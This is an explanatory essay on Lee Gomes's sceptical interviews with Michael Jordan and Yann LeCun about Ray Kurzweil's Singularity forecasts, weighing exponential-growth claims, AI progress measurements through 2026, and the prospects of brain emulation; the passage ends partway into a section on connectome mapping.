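# Lee Gomes's sceptical journalism on Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity

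## Kurzweil's forecast and Gomes's published doubts

Lee Gomes is a San Francisco journalist who has covered the technology industry for newspapers and magazines. In interviews and articles he has questioned some of the larger hopes for artificial intelligence, among them the Singularity. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses that word for a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and people to merge with their machines between then and the Singularity, which he dates to 2045.

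According to *Lee Gomes*, an undated biography on Cisco's news site, Gomes spent nearly two decades writing about technology, much of that time for the Wall Street Journal. He was both a columnist and a beat reporter covering some of the industry's biggest companies. He also wrote for Forbes and the San Jose Mercury News.

Gomes is worth reading on Kurzweil because of the people he questioned. Kurzweil's dates depend on what AI researchers and neuroscientists will achieve by certain years, and Gomes asked two leading AI researchers what they thought of such hopes. Michael I. Jordan, of the University of California, Berkeley, is an authority on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook when Gomes interviewed him, is a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple mathematical units and is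 the basis of today's leading AI. An interviewer can ask a question without believing what it implies, so it matters who said what in these interviews.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast starts from two feedback loops he sees in the history of technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that engineers use the best tools of one generation to design the next, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. It adds that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, which raises the rate of growth itself. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth, in which the doublings come ever closer together.

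Kurzweil accepts that any one method of building computers eventually exhausts its potential, but his law holds that another method then replaces it and growth continues. His evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, ranked by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive methods, from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, describes only the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected it to expire by 2019 and computing to keep improving without it. This was his advance answer to critics who say that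 the curve will prove to be a sigmoid, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Kurzweil extends the argument from computers to technical progress in general, whose rate he assumes doubles every decade. From this he derives his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the starting pace, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, the century adds up to 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000, which is the same order of magnitude. But the calculation depends on the assumed doubling, and "the rate of progress" is much harder to measure than the price of a computer.

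Kurzweil thinks the overall capability of information technology is predictable, even though nobody can say which company or chip design will win. He compares technology to a gas. Physicists cannot predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict the temperature and pressure of the whole. He thinks people fail to see the trend because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume the pace of the last few years will continue.

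### From cheaper computing to 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on both hardware and software. On hardware, Kurzweil (2005) estimated in *A singularity q + a* that a machine would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of every region of the human brain, and noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. Supercomputers at the time could do 10¹⁴. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010, and expected that capacity to cost $1,000 by 2020.

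In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) held that an intelligent computer would need the right software as well as fast hardware, and he expected that software to come from neuroscience. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. On that trend, he expected effective models of all the regions by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to combine the hardware and software, and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. To pass, a computer must converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human being.

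This differs from brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would. Kurzweil wanted to add the brain's methods to those AI researchers already use. The distinction matters for judging his forecast because researchers might build human-level AI by 2029 without having learned much from the brain, in which case his date would be right but his reasoning wrong.

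AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's argument, identifies software as the weak point. Kurzweil shows that scanning tools and brain databases are growing exponentially, and infers that understanding keeps pace. He does not measure that understanding in years or compare it with hardware progress, so his argument does not guarantee that the two will arrive together.

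Kurzweil has kept the date. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he pointed to AI systems that had mastered Go, written essays and passed bar exams, some sooner than experts expected. He also made the test seem almost irrelevant. A program that solved any mathematics problem instantly would obviously not be human, so a machine able to pass would have to hide much of what it could do. By then, he argued, AI would far exceed the best humans in most fields. This is close to what people now call superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work.

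### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil bases the further sixteen-year wait for the Singularity on all the computing power the world produces in a year, rather than on single machines. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the calculation begins in the early 2030s, when $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Kurzweil assumes that the world will by then spend $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. This would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second of new capacity every year, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined.

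Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity, because intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, however, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The intelligence produced in a year would then be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. He calls this the Singularity and dates it to 2045.

AI Impacts found the threshold hard to justify, because if machines match all of humanity in the early 2030s, it is unclear why the disruption would come only once they are a billion times more powerful. The group also noticed that Kurzweil counts the computing power produced each year when he should count the total in use, though it thought this made little difference in practice.

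A further difficulty comes from Kurzweil's own numbers. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings. Fitting them into roughly fifteen years takes a doubling every six months. At one doubling a year, the rate he gave in 2005, they take thirty years and the date moves to around 2060. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doublings coming faster and faster, as the second feedback loop requires, but they have not. By Kurzweil's reckoning in 2024, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is a large gain, but it works out at one doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the rate he gave in 2005. He nevertheless described the Singularity as on schedule. In September 2026 he still held to his forecast, according to a Hungarian news item, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

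The last part of the forecast is the merger of human and artificial intelligence. In the 2005 version, blood-cell-sized robots travel through the brain's capillaries and work alongside its neurons. Biological intelligence stays roughly fixed while the artificial part doubles every year and becomes predominant during the 2030s. In the 2024 version, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud, and by 2045 they have extended their minds millions of times over. Kurzweil uses the merger to answer the fear that machines will displace people. He thinks AI will become an extension of its users and insists the resulting civilization will still be human. He also expects people to be able to scan their brains, store the information and recreate themselves in a faster medium, a process usually called uploading.

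### Good, Vinge and the 2007 summit

Kurzweil did not invent the idea of a Singularity, and earlier versions of it do not rely on his curves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires one sufficiently clever machine and assumes nothing about the price of computing in the decades before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-organized symposium in 1993 that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would set off a runaway change, perhaps beyond any hope of control. Vinge emphasized how little anyone can foresee past that point. Kurzweil borrows from both.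 His machines also redesign themselves, and he too compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which outside observers cannot see. But he believes that people can say a good deal about what lies beyond it, and he gives a year for the Singularity.

By 2007 these ideas had an institution and an annual conference. That September about 600 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for the second Singularity Summit. Its organizer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets*, covered the weekend for Reason magazine, and his report gives a fair idea of what a visiting journalist encountered there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's cofounder, divided believers into schools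 that followed Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and said that the three supported one another though none required the others. Kurzweil, appearing by video link, predicted that within fifteen years a $1,000 laptop would be powerful enough to simulate a human brain, and that AI would arrive before 2030. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought AI was almost certain to arrive within ten years, by 2017, and quite likely to arrive within five.

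The audience also heard dissent from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and that neither output nor life expectancy showed any sign of acceleration. Kurzweil replied that his claims concerned information technology, and that output figures miss how much better the products have become. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim, since elsewhere he lists the size of the economy among the things that grow exponentially.

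Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. More loosely, the word refers to people who expect the Singularity and take part in the movement around it.

### What Gomes wrote

Kurzweil had already answered the kind of testimony that Gomes later gathered. He calls it "scientist's pessimism" and argues that researchers are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will become. His example is the biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, after they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. The example is a good reason for caution when an expert tells Gomes that something is decades away, but it shows only that experts can be too pessimistic and gives no way to tell which ones are.

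*Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014) is a 3 October 2014 interview for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gomes and Jordan discussed brain metaphors, computer vision, big data and the Turing test, and Gomes asked what Jordan would think of a Silicon Valley acquaintance who believed in the Singularity.

The interview with LeCun also ran in IEEE Spectrum. It had appeared by March 2015, when a blogger quoted it in a post titled *Spectrum* (2015). In the extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, Gomes asks why the Singularity movement is so popular in Silicon Valley. He does not name Kurzweil in the question, but LeCun does in his answer, and says that Kurzweil has contributed nothing to the science of AI. Gomes also says he does not think LeCun expects people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in thirty years,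 and LeCun agrees.

In June 2017 the same magazine, IEEE Spectrum, published an article in which Gomes wrote at length in his own voice. *The neuromorphic chip's make-or-break moment* (Gomes, 2017) reports on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the spiking signals of nerve cells. The online version has a blunter title, *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. The article mentions neither Kurzweil nor the Singularity, but it bears on the hope of building intelligence by copying the brain.

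These are three pieces from a long career. This account does not draw on the text of Gomes's 2007 newspaper column.

In these pieces, Gomes offers no argument of his own about exponential growth, and the comparison with a sigmoid is LeCun's. He comes closest to the subject in 2017, when he wrote that it remained to be seen how far deep learning would take researchers toward general intelligence. He is more forceful about the brain, and put it to Jordan that engineers who speak of "neurons" and "synapses" on their chips are abusing the language of biology. He also asked LeCun about the "sociology" of the Singularity movement, which suggests he doubted that the technical case alone explained its following.

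## Whether exponential growth leads to superhuman machines

Gomes asked LeCun why the Singularity was so popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun's answer included an observation he credited to the physicist Neil Gershenfeld, that the first part of a sigmoid looks a lot like an exponential. In the extracts in Rough Type, LeCun adds that progress that now looks exponential will very likely hit a physical, economic or societal limit and then level off.

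LeCun had made the argument more fully in KDnuggets' *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (February 2014). He said that friction separates a sigmoid from an exponential, and that futurists seem to assume there will be none. He thought futurists had an incentive to make bold predictions, particularly ones they wanted to come true.

### How a sigmoid hides its ceiling

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows the equation dx/dt = kx, which gives an exponential. Friction slows the growth as the quantity approaches a ceiling L, so the equation becomes dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). Its solution is the logistic function, the standard sigmoid:

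x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when x reaches half of its ceiling L. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve nearly matches the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The sigmoid is lower than that exponential by a fraction of exactly x/L. It is 1 percent lower when x is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 50 percent lower at the midpoint.

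Suppose the exponential doubles every year, and start the clock when the sigmoid stands at 1 percent of its ceiling:

| Years later | Sigmoid (% of ceiling) | Matching exponential (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 64.6 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 259 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 1,034 |

The midpoint comes after about 6.6 years, or fewer than seven doublings. For the first few years, ordinary measurement error could hide the difference.

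Early data can't show where the ceiling is, either. If the ceiling were a thousand times higher and the midpoint ten doublings later, the early part of the curve would barely change, so the same measurements would fit both curves. This is a problem for any forecast that extends a trend line, including Kurzweil's. But it doesn't help LeCun predict when the curve will bend. For that he would need evidence about a particular limit, such as the supply of electricity or of investors' money, and in his answer to Gomes he names only broad kinds of limit.

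LeCun also told KDnuggets that the Singularity assumes an asymptote, by which he meant growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's forecast doesn't need one, because even his "double" exponential is finite at every date.

Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over from the old one, which amounts to a chain of sigmoids, or S-curves. Such a chain can look exponential for a long time if each successor arrives promptly and has a much higher ceiling than the last. The history of computing makes this plausible for hardware, but it doesn't guarantee that another successor will arrive. It also leaves open whether faster hardware makes machines more intelligent.

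### Allen's objection about software

Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, argued that last point in an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, written with his colleague Mark Greaves. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, because neither brain science nor AI research appeared to be improving exponentially.

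He and Greaves blamed a "complexity brake", meaning that scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. In the passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they add that major conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted. The brake is friction in LeCun's sense, since it would make each advance harder than the last.

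Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had paraphrased the title of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) but appeared not to have read it, and that he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil also treated the objection as an old one, since critics of his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had already told him that software would not keep up with hardware. But the 2005 book relied on neuroscience to supply the software, and Allen doubted that it could, so pointing to the book doesn't settle the matter.

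AI Impacts thought that Allen had not settled the question either. Even if progress is slow and has far to go, superhuman machines might still arrive by 2045. Judging this requires measurements of how fast brain science and AI are moving, and researchers now have some for AI.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much more researchers could get from the same amount of computing. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. They trained small models on different combinations of published recipes for building models and public collections of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two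 gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling roughly every thirteen months, not counting gains from faster chips.

That is at least as fast as the hardware gains Kurzweil reported in 2024, and it is strong evidence against Allen's claim that AI research wasn't improving exponentially. But the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, and covered only the first stage of training. Most of the gains came from better collections of text, which isn't where Kurzweil expected them to come from. The whole approach belongs to Allen's third route, building something from scratch.

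### Gomes's billion-dollar question

Gomes also doubted how general AI could become. Jordan had said that with an unrestricted grant of $1 billion he would work on natural language processing, the handling of ordinary human language by computers. In the 2014 interview, Gomes asked whether the money could buy "the big enchilada of AI: machines that think like people". Jordan said he would start with something smaller, perhaps a system that answered questions about geography. Gomes replied that it seemed disappointing to spend a billion dollars and still perhaps end up with a system that worked in just one domain.

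Gomes expressed the disappointment in his own words, but the prospect came from Jordan's research plan. It did not trouble Jordan, who said that vision research had started with faces and speech recognition with single words, and that both had then broadened.

His example of a hard question was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" Google's search engine handled the word "not" badly at the time. The question is also tricky because Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose all have rivers. San Francisco is probably the biggest city without one, so Oakland is a reasonable answer, depending on what counts as near. Today's leading chatbots can work through a question like this without anyone having first built a geography system.

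The same models also translate, write software and do mathematics. They get much of this breadth from pretraining on text about nearly everything. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards them for good results. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

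AI models that score well on benchmarks in one domain tend to score well in others, according to a January 2026 entry in *Data Insights* by the research group Epoch AI. This is the opposite of what Gomes feared. Mathematicians already use these general models. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial research contribution.

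But a model that can work in many domains may still fail at a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although those two lead its general index of AI capabilities. *Notes*, from the AI evaluation group METR, reports a similar result for earlier models: software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark. So Gomes's worry about a one-domain machine is out of date, but his larger question of whether money can buy a machine that does everything a person's mind can do is still open.

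### Slower growth in chips, faster progress in models

Since 2024, the rates of progress in AI and hardware have moved in opposite directions, which suggests that progress in AI does not simply follow hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. It sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. These figures include the effect of more spending as well as better chips, whereas Kurzweil's curve measures computing per dollar.

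This slowdown is weak evidence of LeCun's bend. If sales followed a single sigmoid, a drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth would mean they had reached about half their ceiling and could double only once more. Instead they kept growing 2.5-fold a year for at least two years, a total increase of more than sixfold. A temporary surge followed by steady exponential growth fits better. The biggest installations show no slowdown either. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

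Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take a person. Its growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

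Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, changed even more sharply in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that they are key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which adds that measures of what the models can do did not accelerate to match.

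In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the jump occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the new slope reflects catching up and should not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

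The same data give Kurzweil some of his best support. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Radar Digital similarly reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. One method stalled, another took over, and then the first began to improve again. This looks a lot like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, though in training methods rather than hardware, and over only a few years.

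In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with entries up to late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both speed-ups may just mark when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. On that reading, the overall pace has doubled once but has not yet gone through a series of ever-shorter doublings, so the speed-ups do not show that progress will keep accelerating.

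### What the growth figures measure

The amount of computing used to train a model has become a poor guide to its abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's post. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, in what was then the largest known training run. Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms.

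Hardware still matters, because researchers use it to find those improvements and companies use it to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Allen was right that faster chips alone would not be enough, but the software he thought would lag has been improving quickly.

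Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Rising top scores therefore overstate the progress per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the price of any fixed level of performance has nevertheless fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, which is far faster than the improvement on Kurzweil's hardware curve.

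Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that AI capability has no proper scale. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can say that ten points on a benchmark always stand for the same gain in ability. Without such a scale, the claims that AI is improving exponentially or following a sigmoid have no definite meaning. This objection applies equally to Kurzweil and LeCun. One can still ask whether a machine can do a particular job by a particular year, which is a better way to judge the 2029 forecast.

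### Kurzweil's 2029 forecast

Gomes asked Jordan in 2014 whether a machine would pass the Turing test, Kurzweil's original standard for 2029, in his lifetime. Jordan expected abilities to accumulate slowly, probably without a single moment when a new intelligent entity arrived, and thought the test would end up as an unimportant media event. Gomes remarked that systems like Google's were useful but "would never be confused with being a human being". That was a fair description of a search engine in 2014, but people can plainly mistake a modern chatbot for a human, so Kurzweil's date now looks cautious if the standard is fluent conversation.

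Forecasts disagree about superhuman AI, which is the more demanding standard. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems matching Nobel laureates across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this. It is now late 2026, and all six models failed Epoch AI's November trial. This suggests that the doubts were sound, since a system of that kind should be able to handle a research group's ordinary work. But released models are incomplete evidence, as 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index.

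METR found that its time-horizon measure had doubled every seven months since 2019. In 2025 it predicted that within five years, or by about 2030, AI would automate many software tasks that now take a person a month (Ge, Bastani and Bastani 2026). The prediction covers only software. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple eight-parameter model in which AI does 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. The estimate predates the latest fall in pretraining loss, which might bring the date forward if the fall reflects more than delayed research.

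Much of the disagreement is about how much AI speeds up its own development, which is the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops and the core of Good's argument. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, of METR, calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, this makes its researchers more than twice as productive. The gap between the two figures matters because writing code is only part of research, and the rest (choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish, working out what went wrong) may become the new bottleneck, which would be another form of Allen's brake. If AI takes over those parts as well, progress could accelerate far more than it has so far.

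So 2029 is a reasonable but uncertain guess for superhuman AI. It falls between Anthropic's forecast and Kwa's, and the faster progress in models since 2024 makes it more likely than a skeptic would have thought when Gomes interviewed Jordan. Kurzweil deserves credit for holding to a date that many experts thought absurdly early. But his hardware curve now gives it little support, because the recent gains came largely from better data and training methods, while growth in chip sales slowed. The best reason for doubt is that, with three years left, even the leading models still fall short on the everyday work of a small research group.

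## Whether progress in AI brings brain emulation closer

Kurzweil thinks that researchers will learn to build human-level AI by studying the brain, and that people will later upload their minds into computers. Either claim could be true without the other. Gomes raised doubts about both with the scientists he interviewed.

### Kurzweil's two claims

Kurzweil's 2001 essay described copying the brain's design as the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software of intelligence. Researchers could freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. He expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan brains from the inside.

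In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013) for Fortune, Kurzweil said he thinks the whole neocortex runs a single algorithm. In his theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons, and each module learns to recognize a pattern. If that were right, engineers would have one small circuit to understand instead of hundreds of specialized ones. Kurzweil admitted that much of neuroscience assumes the opposite. He expected a functioning artificial brain by 2029.

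Kurzweil expects uploading to come later than a machine that can pass the Turing test. In a 2006 lecture, published as Kurzweil (2007), he said "not until the 2040's". A machine can pass the test by resembling any human being, whereas an upload has to be one particular person. He also rejected the idea that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it works. Nobody can reproduce a person atom by atom, so the engineers must know which features matter. On his account, then, uploading requires an understanding of the brain that AI built without studying the brain would not provide.

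In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two ways engineers might upload a mind. They could replace the brain part by part over time, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Kurzweil's plan to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s would do neither, although he sometimes describes its benefits in similar terms. In remarks reported by NAB Amplify, he said the advantage of the cloud is that "it's completely backed up". But the backup would cover only the artificial part of the mind, and engineers would still have to scan or replace the biological part.

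### What Jordan and LeCun told Gomes about the brain

Gomes told Jordan in 2014 that computer scientists who describe the brain seemed to him to make "horribly reductionist statements" that neuroscientists would never make. He objected to chip designers' talk of "neurons" and "synapses" because, he said, a real neuron is an enormously complex living cell.

Jordan would not generalize about the two professions, but he agreed that a deep-learning "neuron" is a cartoon. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

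y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The function f makes the output nonlinear, so that many layers of units can represent patterns that one weighted sum could not. If f is the logistic function, the S-curve from the previous section, this is logistic regression, a statistical method that Jordan dated to the 1950s and that had nothing to do with neurons. A biological neuron does far more than this unit, and matching its complexity takes a modern network of five to eight layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

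Deep learning networks also learn differently from biological ones. In backpropagation, the program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process on more examples. Jordan thought it "pretty clear" that the brain doesn't learn this way, and he credited much of deep learning's success to this departure from biology.

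He expected neuroscientists to need decades or even hundreds of years to understand the brain's deep principles. Nobody knew how neurons store information or what algorithms they run, so engineers could not yet design intelligent systems based on how the brain works. This directly challenged Kurzweil, whose predictions depended on having models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s.

Neuroscience has still contributed more than Jordan's answers might suggest. Quanta Magazine traces the perceptron, an early learning machine, partly to the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that use strengthens connections in the brain. It traces image-recognition networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that layers of cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to increasingly complex shapes. Engineers took a few general ideas from this work and left out most of the biology. When Gomes asked Jordan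 if he would ban the brain as a model for computing, he said no, because researchers should take inspiration wherever they find it.

LeCun took much the same position. When Gomes asked him for his least favorite description of deep learning, he chose "It works just like the brain". In the extracts in Rough Type, he warns that this comparison gives the field an aura of magic and leads to hype, and that AI has already gone through several "winters" after people promised too much. Gomes had noticed that LeCun says "units" rather than "neurons", and LeCun confirmed that he does not claim that his models resemble the brain. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compared copying the brain to the work of Clément Ader, a French inventor who modeled his aircraft on a bat. Ader's machine left the ground in 1890, but the Wright brothers' design led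 to practical flight.

### Chips that imitate neurons

Gomes made a similar comparison in his 2017 IEEE Spectrum article on neuromorphic chips. An ordinary processor evaluates ones and zeros in step with a master clock. A neuromorphic chip is built from "spiking neurons", nodes that count the electrical pulses reaching them. If enough pulses arrive within a set time, the node sends out one or more of its own. Programmers give the connections different weights, so that one pattern of output spikes can mean "cat" and another "chair". A node does nothing until a pulse arrives, which saves energy. IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million of these nodes in an area the size of a postage stamp.

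At first nobody agreed on what the chips were for, beyond somehow helping brain research. When deep learning became popular, researchers found that their chips could run its networks, and they hoped to sell low-power versions for data centers and phones. This put them in competition with the rest of the semiconductor industry. Deep learning mostly needs matrix multiplication, which simple conventional chips do very well.

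William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Gomes that TrueNorth's demonstrations had used an early and less accurate form of deep learning, and that the energy advantage disappeared after accounting for accuracy. Dally worked for a competitor, but Steve Furber, who led the neuromorphic project SpiNNaker, also said that nobody had yet shown a high-volume use in which the chips beat the alternative.

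A deeper problem, according to Gomes, was that researchers did not know whether spikes are central to how the mind works or just a by-product of its biology. He repeated the common observation that aviation advanced only after inventors stopped copying birds' flapping wings and learned to use thrust and lift. Critics thought neuromorphic engineers were making the same mistake by imitating biology too closely. The engineers disagreed, and Gomes did not say who was right.

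So far the evidence favours the critics. Furber guessed, with 80 percent confidence, that low-power chips for phones would arrive in about five years, or around 2022. In a review, Kudithipudi (2025) described some neuromorphic chips as just entering the early commercial market, but still asked whether the field was ready for its "AlexNet moment", a reference to the image-recognition program that won over much of the AI world to deep learning in 2012. The leading AI models of 2026 did not need neuromorphic chips, though the chips may yet find a market where power is scarce.

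Those models do not depend on a theory of the neocortex either. They still use weighted sums and backpropagation, the methods Jordan called unlike the brain. Kurzweil was therefore wrong about where the software would come from. A skeptic would also be wrong to rule out superhuman AI just because nobody can copy the brain, since there may be other ways to build it. Gomes does not make this argument in the three pieces, and his own analogy counts against it, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

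### What an emulation would need

When Gomes raised the idea of uploading within 30 years, LeCun replied, "Not anytime soon." Thirty years from that interview is about 2045, which is almost exactly Kurzweil's date for uploading.

An upload would have to be an emulation rather than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that reproduces what a system does, and an emulation as one that does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

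In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which by this definition would be a simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. That is a lot of data per person, but the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields and can't distinguish individual neurons.

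### Mapping the wiring

An emulation starts with a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

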